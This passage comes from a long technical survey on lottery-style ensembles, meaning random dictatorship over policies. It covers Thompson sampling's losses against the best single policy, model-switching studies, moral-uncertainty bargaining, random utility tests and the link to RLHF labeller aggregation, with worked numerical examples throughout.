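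*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. One model's complete chain of reasoning often helps a second model, but the chain may contain the answer, so the second model's success doesn't prove that it continued the first model's reasoning.

If a written history helps a plan survive a change of model, it should help a bad plan survive too. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 58,000 runs on the same 500 software tasks. Most runs included one switch between a cheaper and a stronger model from the same company. The second model always inherited the edited files. In some runs it also received the full history, and in others none of it. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each arrangement recovered.

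| Switch | Full history | No history |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to stronger, Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Cheaper to stronger, GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to cheaper, Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to cheaper, GPT | 79% | 53% |

A cheaper model did better with the stronger model's history, but a stronger model did better without the cheaper model's. With the Claude models, discarding all the cheaper model's work and starting again solved more tasks than continuing from the full history, and cost $0.90 per task instead of $1.61. Changing the member in charge is therefore not enough to end a bad plan if the new member picks it up from the history. This may also help explain why mixing worked best for two models of similar strength, since neither had to continue from work much worse than its own.

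Ganz and colleagues chose their switch points in advance, whereas random redrawing switches many times, so their results do not directly apply to random redrawing. The best arrangement also depends on when information arrives. In some tasks, the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, so only the second model saw the complete problem. Switching from the cheaper to the stronger Claude model in these tasks recovered 86% of the gap even with the full history, compared with 31% for the opposite switch.

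A system can also time the switch based on how the task is going. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a rule that hands a task from a cheap model to a stronger one based on the task's features and the progress so far. With this rule, the system solved 159 of 274 tasks from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, compared with 137 when it switched at a fixed step, at a similar cost. Switching at a nearby step could work as well, so the exact moment mattered less than these scores might suggest.

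## What does the lottery cost compared with the best single policy?

In the courier example, member A's route earned 4 and member B's earned 5, so drawing one of them each morning earned 4.5 on average. Following B every day would have earned 5. A lottery always earns less on average than its best member unless its members are equally good, and the shortfall can be much larger when no member follows the best policy.

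### The averaging inequality

Suppose an episode under member i has expected utility Vᵢ, by any one utility function, and the system draws member i with probability wᵢ. The drawn member makes every decision, so

EU(lottery) = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ

Write V* for the highest of the members' values. No Vᵢ is greater than V*, and the weights add up to 1, so

Σ wᵢ Vᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ V* = V*

The two sides are equal only if every member that the system might draw is as good as the best one. Otherwise the lottery loses

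Σ wᵢ (V* − Vᵢ)

which is each member's shortfall times its chance of running the episode. If one of ten heads averages 10 points and the other nine average 8, a uniform draw averages 8.2 and loses 1.8.

This holds even if the designer doesn't know which member is best. The designer can average each Vᵢ over the possibilities, and the member with the highest average still does at least as well in expectation as the draw. The result also holds for a risk-averse designer, as long as the utility function expresses that risk aversion.

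The inequality requires the system to draw a policy before the episode and keep it throughout. A system that redraws at every step can produce sequences of actions that no member would produce, which is how the absent-minded driver beat both fixed plans. The inequality also leaves out any value people place on the draw itself, for instance because it is fair.

### A safe option that no member wants

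Even the best member may be far worse than the best available policy. Suppose an agent has a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn it can enter a combination or pass. The correct combination earns 10, a wrong one earns 1, and passing earns 9. All million combinations are equally likely, so a guess is worth

10 × 0.000001 + 1 × 0.999999 = 1.000009

Passing is worth almost nine times as much, but Thompson sampling never passes. It draws one combination as its hypothesis and takes the action that would be best if that combination were correct. That action is always to enter the combination, because 10 is more than 9.

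This comparison is myopic, meaning it counts only the reward for the current turn and ignores what a wrong guess reveals. If the agent has the same suitcase for many turns, finding the combination lets it earn 10 instead of 9 on every later turn. The search takes about 500,000 guesses on average, and each wrong guess earns 8 less than passing, so searching increases total reward only if the agent has more than about 4.5 million turns. Thompson sampling starts the search no matter how few turns there are.

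Suppose the rules also let an agent that passes test one combination, earning 9 whether or not the combination is correct. Guessing then has no advantage, because passing reveals just as much. Thompson sampling still guesses, and it loses about 4 million points on average before it finds the combination.

In voting terms, the suitcase example is an election with a million members, each of which ranks its own combination first and passing second. Random dictatorship never selects passing, the compromise option, because it counts only first choices. Adding up the members' utilities would easily select passing, and so would majority votes between pairs of options, since 999,999 of the million members prefer passing to any given combination.

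Brandl and colleagues study a different lottery, the maximal lottery. It picks an option with certainty if a majority prefers that option to each of the others, and randomises only if no such option exists. In the suitcase example, it would pass every time. They note that random dictatorship randomises over all the options in almost all elections.

The lottery's behaviour also depends on whether the designer represents uncertainty as several hypotheses or as randomness within one. If the lock had a new random combination on every turn, a single hypothesis could describe it completely. Passing would be the best action under that hypothesis, so Thompson sampling would pass too. The odds on the first turn are the same in both versions, and an agent that maximised its expected reward for that turn would pass in both.

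Robots can have the same problem. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car approaching pedestrians whose destinations are unknown. One way to control the car is to train a separate "clairvoyant expert" for each possible set of destinations. Each expert acts as if its set were certain to be correct, so none is trained to choose actions that would be safe in every case or would reveal the destinations.

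To solve this, Lee and colleagues train another network that receives the experts' advice and the car's current beliefs, then adds a correction to the recommended action. This improved on the experts in every task they tried. Their baseline combined the experts' advice rather than drawing one expert at random, so the weakness can affect any system whose members all act as if the answer were already known, including those that don't use a lottery.

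### Members with rival interests

When members want different things, the best single policy depends on how one combines their utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a weighted sum. They prove that, unless the sum counts only one person's welfare, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total, whatever each member's chance of being drawn.

A small example with two people shows how this can happen.

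| Policy | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Right | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first person would choose Left and the second would choose Right, so the lottery's expected total is 0, compared with 2 for Middle. Each person also expects 0 from the lottery, so both would be better off with Middle.

The proof constructs a similar case. People's strong preferences cancel out in the total, leaving only a weak preference that everyone shares. But each person's favourite policy depends almost entirely on their strong preference, so the lottery hardly ever picks a policy that serves the shared one.

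The loss can also fall on a minority. Suppose one person gains 1,000 from Left and loses 1,000 from Right, while each of a hundred others loses 1 from Left and gains 1 from Right. The totals are 900 for Left and −900 for Right, yet a lottery with equal weights picks Right about 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues trace the worst case to this pattern, in which a few people care a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The lottery doesn't account for how strong each preference is, which is also why nobody gains by exaggerating.

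They then measured the loss on four sets of real human choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. For example, a margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%.

| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
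| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are limited because the extreme pattern did not occur in the data. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on whether a given feature should count for or against a recipient, but disagreed about how much. A second theorem caps the loss at a fixed multiple of the average distance between each person's preferences and the group's average, so people with similar preferences can't lose much.

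Still, 42% is a large loss, and the food dataset had only 19 participants. Each question in these datasets stood alone, so drawing a new person for every question would give the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all of them. The results therefore don't measure how much welfare a lottery loses in a task like the corridor, where the value of one step depends on the next.

A planner who can compare people's utilities could recover some of the loss without making anyone worse off in expectation. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, among other options, maximising total welfare while giving each person at least what they would expect from the lottery. The lottery's expected result meets this condition, so the best policy that meets it has at least as high a total. But this policy depends on how strongly people say they feel, so they again have a reason to exaggerate.

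### One bad member in charge

The lottery sometimes gives a terrible member complete control of an episode. If nine members score 10 per episode and the tenth scores −1,000, a uniform draw averages −91. The tenth member has a 65% chance of being drawn at least once in the first ten episodes and a 99.5% chance in the first fifty. A majority vote at each step would block any action that only this member chose.

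Reducing the bad member's weight lowers the expected loss, which is its weight times its shortfall, but that loss has a limit only if the shortfall does. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, every possible effect on people's welfare has an exact opposite, so a person's worst outcome is only as bad as their best is good. Someone whom the lottery picks with probability 0.9 can therefore expect at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of their best outcome. Few real tasks offer such a guarantee, and the damage from a car crash remains after the episode ends, unlike in a game that resets.

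### Bargaining before the draw

Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a similar lottery for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

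Without the negotiation, Newberry and Ord's version would be a random dictatorship. With it, they think "dictator" is the wrong word, because the winning vote may be for a compromise.

The lottery gives every delegate a reason to negotiate. A bloc with 51% of the votes can ignore everyone else under majority rule, but it loses a proportional lottery 49% of the time, so it gains by finding an option the others would accept. In the suitcase example, a delegate who is certain of one combination has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting it entered, and so expects a payoff of 1.000009. An agreement to pass gives every delegate 9, so all million would sign it.

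Newberry and Ord's own example is a diner, Kira, whose credence is divided among four theories:

- 40% in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie.
- 30% in a theory that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams.
- 10% in a theory that counts all animals and favours lentil curry.
- 20% in a theory that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes.

A plain draw would select the pork pie 40% of the time. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because none of them would strongly object to it. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, since the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory favours each dish.

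Even with bargaining, the draw can produce a bad result, and Newberry and Ord admit that the method looks less attractive once an option that almost everyone shunned has won. They suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes, so that the lottery only determines each side's bargaining power. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can stay ignorant of the deception, which real politicians would eventually notice.

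*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) begins with a simpler remedy, dividing the resources. In its example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under this remedy, she should give 60% of the money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

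If both theories' values are on the same scale, we can calculate how much expected value Jane loses by splitting her money. Suppose she has 100 units of money and, under each theory, a unit does 5 units of good at the better charity and 1 at the other. Giving everything to deworming has an expected value of 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340. The 60/40 split has an expected value of 308, about 9% less. A lottery that gave everything to deworming with probability 0.6, and otherwise everything to the other charity, would also have an expected value of 308. Splitting the money therefore loses as much as the lottery on average, but it guarantees that both charities get some.

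Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a voting lottery can also represent shares of a budget or of time. But dividing a budget or time between plans works only if part of a plan is worth something. In the ten-step corridor, for example, giving L and R five steps each achieves nothing.

For decisions that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. The theories can make contracts before the draw. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe.

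| Choice | All animals equal | Canary worth a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is no theory's favourite, but both prefer it to the coin toss, so they agree to it in advance. (The paper's own table gives 16 and 8 for this option, which doesn't match its numbers of survivors, but the theories would reach the same agreement with those figures.)

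When several agreements are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the one with the largest product of the theories' gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying one theory's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. So neither the draw nor the bargaining requires comparing the theories' scales. The 9% loss in Jane's case does depend on that comparison, so someone who thinks the theories have no common scale can reject the figure.

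Sometimes the theories have no deal to make. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence in one that forbids it. The lottery then leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper therefore offers a second version that lets the theories bargain in the same way but then takes the option most likely to win the draw.

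The range of possible deals also depends on how many decisions the parties negotiate at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person who is torn equally between two theories and faces two decisions. The first decision matters mainly to one theory and the second mainly to the other. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and a coin toss settles each decision. If they bargain over both together, each can concede the decision that matters less to it. An ensemble that draws a policy separately for each episode misses such trades between episodes.

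Unlike a random draw, bargaining would require each member of an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the value of plans that it would never follow itself. This would take a lot of extra computation, because a head's Q-values estimate the return only if the same head chooses all the later actions.

### When a losing episode pays off later

The comparisons so far, except for the long search for the combination, leave out what the agent might learn. A draw that loses reward in one episode can teach the agent something that increases its reward in later ones.

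Suppose an agent chooses between two paths every day. The familiar path gives a reward of 5. The unfamiliar path gives 10, unless wolves live there, in which case it gives −1,000. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance of wolves, so the unfamiliar path's expected reward for the day is −91. If the agent maximises each day's expected reward, it takes the familiar path, learns nothing about the wolves, and faces the same choice with the same beliefs the next day. It therefore never takes the unfamiliar path, even if there are no wolves and that path is better.

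Thompson sampling draws the hypothesis that there are no wolves on 90% of days, so it soon tries the path. If no wolves appear, it earns 10 a day from then on.

Adding occasional random actions is less reliable than Thompson sampling. Suppose the agent acts at random with probability 1/t on day t, and the hypothesis places the wolves on the path only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. There is about a 29% chance that the agent never acts at random on any of those days. It could then avoid the path on those days for ever, and they might be the ones that matter most. Random actions at a constant rate would eventually expose the error, but they would continue to waste days afterwards. Thompson sampling keeps testing the path on the disputed days until the evidence shows whether the wolves are there, and it stops experimenting where all the remaining hypotheses agree.

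The same procedure is dangerous if the wolves are real. On the first day, Thompson sampling takes the unknown path with probability 0.9, whether the wolves would cause a loss of 1,000 or a billion. Because it ignores the size of the loss, an unlikely threat doesn't stop it from exploring, but it is just as likely to take the path when the wolves are there.

An agent that plans ahead can weigh the stakes and still learn. Suppose it survives an attack and can return to the familiar path. Over N days, trying the unknown path once and then taking whichever path proved better has an expected total of

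0.9 × 10N + 0.1 × (−1,000 + 5(N − 1)) = 9.5N − 100.5

while always taking the familiar path pays 5N. The experiment is worthwhile if the agent has at least 23 days. If the wolves cost a million, it needs about 22,000. In both cases, the agent knows what to do on the first day without drawing anything.

### Why draw if a fixed plan is at least as good?

This is true in general for a learner that knows the prior, remembers everything and wants the highest expected total reward. As explained earlier, such a learner can replace any random way of acting with a lottery over complete plans. By the averaging inequality, at least one of these plans does as well as the lottery. If there are finitely many plans, the best of them is therefore optimal, and it involves no randomness.

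Finding that plan is usually impractical. Arumugam and Griffiths explain that the number of possible states of knowledge grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a simple environment. Posterior sampling, as Osband and colleagues point out, has to solve only one sampled environment per episode. The regret bounds described earlier show that this approach can perform well over a long run.

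The shortcut can still miss valuable information. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, exactly one of k ordinary actions gives a reward of 1. A special action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the winning action's index, so taking it once identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never takes the special action, because its reward is at most 1/2 and it therefore isn't the best action under any hypothesis. With 1,000 ordinary actions, Thompson sampling needs about 500 tries on average to find the winner, while a good planner takes the special action first and identifies the winner in one try.

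*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) proposes a method that weighs an action's expected regret against the information it would provide. The method can choose an action purely for what it reveals about other actions. It can also gather information that is useful only when combined with later observations, and it avoids gathering information that wouldn't affect any decision.

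The gap can be very large when the learner chooses a combination of items at once. Zhang and Combes proved that Thompson sampling's regret in such problems can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that adding a fixed amount of forced exploration does not solve the problem. This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which are averages over the prior.

### What Thompson sampling optimises

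Thompson's method was not originally designed to optimise any stated objective. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found one that fits it. In a bandit with two arms, the method pulls each arm with exactly the probabilities that minimise

(expected regret)² + ν × (expected reward)

where both expectations concern the next pull. The first term favours the arm that looks better. The second counts immediate reward as a cost, which shifts some pulls to the other arm. Its strength, ν, is the covariance between the difference in the arms' average payouts and a variable that is +1 if the first arm is better and −1 if the second is. It is large when the learner is unsure which arm is better and a mistake would be expensive, and it falls to zero once the learner is certain.

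For example, suppose the first arm pays 0.5 and the second has a fixed but unknown payout, which is 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.1 otherwise. Then ν is 0.384. Always pulling the first arm scores 0.2176, and always pulling the second scores 0.2189. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm 40% of the time and scores 0.2166, which is the minimum.

Qu and colleagues prove that multiplying ν by any constant other than 1 would, for some priors, make the learner commit to one arm while the other might still be better. But Thompson sampling minimises this formula one pull at a time, and it isn't the best policy for the long-run objective they derive it from, the sum of the squared regrets over all rounds. In a test with two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, an approximation of the best policy had over 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds.

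One reason is that Thompson sampling can be too cautious. If two arms look equally good on average but one is more uncertain, pulling the uncertain one gives up no expected reward and provides more information. The best policy therefore always pulls it, while Thompson sampling doesn't favor it.

Randomising can be optimal for this objective because the objective squares the regret. For ordinary discounted reward, the expected total is linear in the probability of pulling each arm, so there is always an optimal choice that pulls one arm with certainty. Qu and colleagues' result therefore explains how Thompson sampling balances learning and earning, but it isn't a reason to randomise when the only goal is reward.

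Exploration is worth more to a learner that cares more about future rewards. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, point out that when later rewards count for less, even the optimal strategy sometimes settles permanently on an inferior arm, because searching for a better one would sacrifice more reward than it was likely to gain. They found that Thompson sampling can then do badly compared with rules that weigh this trade-off directly. An agent with only a few episodes left has even less to gain from drawing a policy that earns less now.

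### Where randomness itself helps

The argument for a fixed plan assumes that the environment does not respond to the agent's choice of policy. Suppose an adversary who knows the agent's policy places a reward at one exit of the ten-step corridor. If the agent always goes left, the adversary puts the reward on the right, and the agent earns nothing. If the agent draws L or R with equal probability after the adversary places the reward, it earns 1/2 on average wherever the reward is. The averaging inequality still holds for each placement, since R earns 1 when the reward is on the right, but neither member is better for both placements.

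An adversary who could move the reward after seeing the agent's first step would defeat the lottery too, because that step reveals which member policy was sampled.

The best weights for the draw also depend on the adversary's options, not on how many members favour each plan. If nine heads favoured the left exit and one the right, a uniform draw would go left 90% of the time. The adversary would put the reward on the right, and the agent would earn only 0.1 on average. Brandl and colleagues show that maximal lotteries come from this kind of reasoning. They are the best random strategies in a game where two players each name an option and are scored by the majority for one option over the other.

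Randomness can also help parallel learners that share their data. Ten programs following the same fixed rule would all go to the same exit. If each draws L or R independently, they have a 99.8% chance of visiting both exits in the first round. A coordinator could guarantee this without randomness by sending five programs each way, so the draw is useful mainly when the programs can't communicate and nothing distinguishes one from another. The absent-minded driver has a similar problem because he can't tell his two junctions apart.

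## Can an observer tell the lottery from a single random agent?

Suppose an observer can see what a system chooses but not how. The system might draw one of ten heads, or it might be a single agent whose choices vary at random. Economists have a theory for this kind of problem because they can record what people buy but can't see the preferences behind the purchases.

### Random utility and its tests

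In a random utility model, choices look as if someone had drawn a utility function from a fixed distribution and then picked the option with the highest utility. The probability of choosing option x from a menu A (the set of options on offer) is

ρ(x, A) = the probability that the drawn function gives x the highest utility in A

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki point out in *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019) that these choices look random only to someone who cannot see the drawn utility. The same formula can describe a population whose members have different fixed tastes, or one person whose tastes vary. Bootstrapped DQN also fits this formula, with the heads' Q-values as the utility functions.

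An observer who can change the menu can test the model by checking whether adding an option ever raises another option's probability. Under the model, it can't, because a head that ranks x highest in a large menu also ranks it highest in any smaller menu that contains x. Economists call this property of the probabilities regularity. It rules out the "attraction effect", in which shoppers buy a product more often when a slightly worse version of it is on the shelf.

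Majority voting can violate regularity, which a lottery over the same heads always satisfies. Suppose three heads rank three options abc, bca and cab, from best to worst. In pairwise votes, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two to one. Whichever option the heads elect from all three therefore loses to one of the others in a pairwise vote. The elected option has probability 0 when the menu contains only it and the option that beats it, but positive probability when the third option is added.

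Some choice patterns satisfy regularity but fit no random utility model. Suppose a system picks a over b half the time. The share for a stays at 50% when either c or d is added to the menu alone, but drops to 30% when both are added. A random utility model can't produce this drop, because a member policy that switches away from a when both are added must prefer c or d to a, and it would have switched when that option was added alone.

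Block and Marschak (1960) expressed this reasoning as a set of inequalities. For every option x and every menu A that contains it,

Σ (−1)ᵏ ρ(x, B) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over every menu B that includes all of A, and k is the number of options that B adds to A. The sum equals the probability that the drawn ranking puts x above the rest of A and below everything outside A, so it can't be negative. (*Dynamic Random Choice* (2021) uses the same event to analyse choices over several periods.) In the example, the sum for option a and the menu of a and b is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. Falmagne (1978) proved the converse, so choice frequencies that pass every inequality fit at least one random utility model.

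Changing the menu of options can also distinguish the lottery from a logit agent, a common kind of single random agent that chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that logit is the only random utility model in which the ratio of two options' probabilities never depends on what else is available. If a logit agent takes the left and right exits of the corridor equally often, adding a near-copy of the left-hand walk reduces the right exit's share to about a third, whereas under the lottery that share stays at half.

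### Choices between lotteries

If the options are themselves lotteries, the tests become simpler. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, prove that choices fit a draw over expected-utility maximisers if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** Adding a lottery to the menu never raises another's probability. This is regularity again.
- **Linearity.** Mixing the same extra lottery into every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For a chooser who isn't random, the matching condition is the independence axiom, under which such mixing never changes which option the chooser prefers.
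- **Extremeness.** The system never chooses a lottery that is only a mixture of others on the menu.
- **Mixture continuity.** When the mixing weights change gradually, so do the choice probabilities.

Suppose the menu in the corridor contains the left exit, the right exit and a fair coin toss between them. L always picks left and R always picks right, so the system never picks the coin toss, even though its own behaviour amounts to one. An agent that valued a fair toss for its own sake would pick it and fail the extremeness test.

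These conditions can also apply to menus of policies. As *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) explains, the model is equivalent to one in which each option is a list of measured outcomes and utility is a weighted sum of them. A policy's expected return is such a weighted sum, taken over its occupancy measure.

### Two lotteries with the same frequencies

Even when choices fit a random utility model, an observer may not be able to tell which utilities the system draws from. Suppose one system draws the ranking abcd or badc (from best to worst) with equal probability, and another draws abdc or bacd with equal probability. Each system picks a and b half the time each when the menu contains both, and always picks whichever is available when it contains only one of them. If the menu is just c and d, each system picks each option half the time. Their choice frequencies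 are therefore identical on all eleven menus with at least two options.

An observer can tell the lottery from a single random agent by seeing two choices made by the same dictator. The observer offers a choice between a and b, then a choice between c and d before the next dictator is drawn.

| Choices | abcd or badc, drawn once | abdc or bacd, drawn once | Either pair, redrawn for each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
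| a, then c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a, then d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b, then c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b, then d | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the system redraws before every choice, the two pairs of rankings remain indistinguishable however long the observer watches.

The members don't need consistent rankings. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to choose between two sets of habits. One picks a over b, b over c, c over a, and a from all three. The other picks the opposite option from every pair, and c from all three. Neither set fits any ranking, but together they produce the same choice frequencies as an even draw between the rankings abc and cba. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) studies choice frequencies that have an irrational explanation as well as a rational one.

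If every member maximises expected utility, the observer can replace the two choices with a single choice among four coin tosses: a or c, a or d, b or c, and b or d. A member that prefers a to b and c to d picks the toss between a and c, which reveals both preferences. The draw between abcd and badc then produces only "a or c" and "b or d", while the other draw produces only "a or d" and "b or c".

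Gul and Pesendorfer proved that single choices between lotteries always identify the distribution of expected-utility preferences. Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives a short proof for money prizes. The proof scales every utility function so that the worst prize is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, then compares a fixed lottery with many slightly altered versions of it. How often the fixed lottery is chosen over each altered version gives the probability that some weighted sum of the other prizes' utilities falls below some threshold. Together, these frequencies give the distribution of every weighted sum, which determines the joint distribution of the utilities by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

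The proof assumes that the members maximise expected utility, which their choices cannot confirm. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) constructs a population whose choice frequencies meet all of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions although nobody in it maximises expected utility. Choice frequencies that fail a condition do show that at least one member does not maximise expected utility.

Small departures from expected utility can make the distribution unidentifiable. The 2026 paper finds that it is still identifiable under one standard model of disappointment aversion. Under another model, which weights the prizes, it is identifiable with three prizes but not with four.

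### What earlier choices reveal

Frick and colleagues extend the theory to choices over time, and their slides use voting as an example. If political preferences persist, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016. The earlier vote may reveal a voter's preferences without having changed them. The two votes are independent only if preferences are independent over time.

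This kind of dependence has limits that an observer can check. Suppose 80% of shoppers choose brand x over y, and 90% of those choose x again next time. Then brand z is added to the first menu and takes customers only from y. The people who choose x are the same as before, so 90% of them should still choose x again. If seeing z changed what they chose next, no dynamic random utility model could explain the change.

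An observer can even estimate how often a system redraws. Suppose it keeps its current utility function with probability s before each choice and otherwise draws again from the same distribution. When it faces the same menu twice, the probability that it repeats a choice of option i is

s + (1 − s) ρ(i)

where ρ(i) is the option's overall share. If L and R are equally likely and 95% of choices repeat, s is 0.9, so the system redraws 10% of the time. The formula gives 50% for a system that redraws before every choice, and 100% for one that never redraws within an episode.

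Frick and colleagues consider utilities that follow a stationary Markov chain, in which the next utility depends only on the current one. They call choices persistent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose an option after having chosen it as after having chosen something else, provided that the second menu has no new options. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, choices are persistent only if the chain is a keep-or-redraw process.

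In many tasks, however, early choices determine the later menus, which can make a genuine lottery appear to fail the tests. In another of their examples, parents choose one of two schools and then arrange after-school care. At one school, 20% choose a private centre over care at home. At the other, which also offers a cheap programme of its own, 30% choose the private centre. The schools may simply have attracted different parents, even though the extra option appears to have raised the centre's share.

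*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows how large this distortion can be. In one example, people choose the same option with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9 on two menus. If everyone had faced both menus, the probabilities would have been 0.5 on one and between 0.45 and 0.5 on the other. The same problem arises in an ensemble, because the states an agent reaches depend on which member was sampled. An observer therefore has to control for the history or assign the menus independently of it.

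Habit is another explanation for repeated choices. A single agent might choose x again because having x changed its tastes, rather than because its tastes favoured x all along. Frick and colleagues' framework separates these explanations by having the agent choose a lottery, with chance then determining the prize. The prize affects later choices if the agent forms habits, but not if the earlier choice matters only because it reveals a taste.

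These tests can distinguish one member staying in charge from the system repeatedly drawing a new one. They can't show that there are separate members, because by Kuhn's theorem a single agent that remembers its own actions can reproduce the per-episode lottery exactly.

### One model in place of the lottery

For some tasks, a single agent doesn't even need a memory to serve everyone as well as the lottery does. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for an AI system that answers separate queries, under three assumptions:

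- Each query is a choice between two responses, and nothing carries over to the next query.
- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features of the response.
- The queries come from a fixed distribution, whatever the system has answered before.

They summarise a system by its impact, which is the average over queries of

(difference in features between the two responses) × (probability of giving the first − 1/2)

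A person's expected welfare, compared with answering at random, is their weight on each feature times the expected impact on that feature, summed over the features. The expected impact is the same whether the system draws one person for all the queries or a new person for each, so expected welfare is also the same.

A single model that answers at random can also produce this impact. Suppose the responses differ only in how detailed they are. Three people in five value each extra unit of detail at 1, and the other two value it at −1. The responses differ by one unit of detail on half the queries and by three units on the other half. A random dictator gives the more detailed response 60% of the time in both cases, which is worth (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3)/2 = 0.2 per query to someone who likes detail.

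The single model uses a logistic curve, so it favours the detailed response more strongly when the gap is larger. If it chooses that response about 54% of the time for the small gap and 62% for the large one, its average impact is also 0.2. Everyone's expected welfare is then the same as under the lottery. An observer could still tell the two systems apart by comparing their answers query by query.

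The match is exact only if the impact lies strictly inside the range the model can produce. If everyone liked detail, the dictator would choose the detailed response with probability 1, which a logistic model can approach arbitrarily closely but never reach.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar lottery hidden in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences. Labellers compare pairs of responses, and training combines their answers without tracking who gave them. If queries have the same distribution in training and in use, the trained model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by picking one of its labellers at random and giving the response that labeller would choose.

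In the limit where labellers always answer consistently, and if each labeller's share of the labels is the same on every query, this is a random dictatorship weighted by those shares. The resemblance is weaker when labellers are inconsistent, because the strength of a labeller's preference then affects how often they pick each response. Labellers can therefore gain by exaggerating their preferences.

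Sequential tasks violate these assumptions. In the corridor, each step determines which cell the agent faces next, so the "queries" don't come from a fixed distribution, and the value of a step depends on later steps. The equivalence holds only if each whole episode counts as one query, in which case drawing a policy per query means drawing one per episode.

### An average that describes no episode

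Even when two systems have the same occupancy measure, that measure may not describe any of their individual episodes. Suppose a robot has ten steps per episode to divide between cleaning and charging, and its owner wants it to spend five on each. One member policy always cleans and the other always charges. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the robot spends an average of five steps per episode on each task, but it spends all ten steps of any given episode on the same task.

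We can measure the failure with a cost equal to the squared difference between the share of steps spent cleaning and 1/2.

| Procedure | Average share spent cleaning | Cost at the average share | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one member per episode | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Redraw at every step | 1/2 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Alternate between the tasks | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing at every step ruined the walks in the corridor, but here it is ten times better than the lottery. Alternating is better still and requires no randomness, though the robot has to remember its last task or see a clock.

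Mutti and colleagues (2022) examine this mismatch in general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Research on goals that depend on the whole distribution of visited states usually scores the average over infinitely many runs, but a real system has only finitely many. They show that optimising the infinite version instead can introduce an error, and they analyse the single-run case in detail.

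In the robot example, the gap shrinks if the owner cares about how time is divided over many episodes. Over n episodes, the lottery's expected loss is 1/(4n), or 0.0025 for a hundred episodes. An owner who needs the floor clean and the battery charged every day can't rely on the average. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary rewards, because the average return depends only on the occupancy measure.

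### A Pareto condition that leads to a lottery

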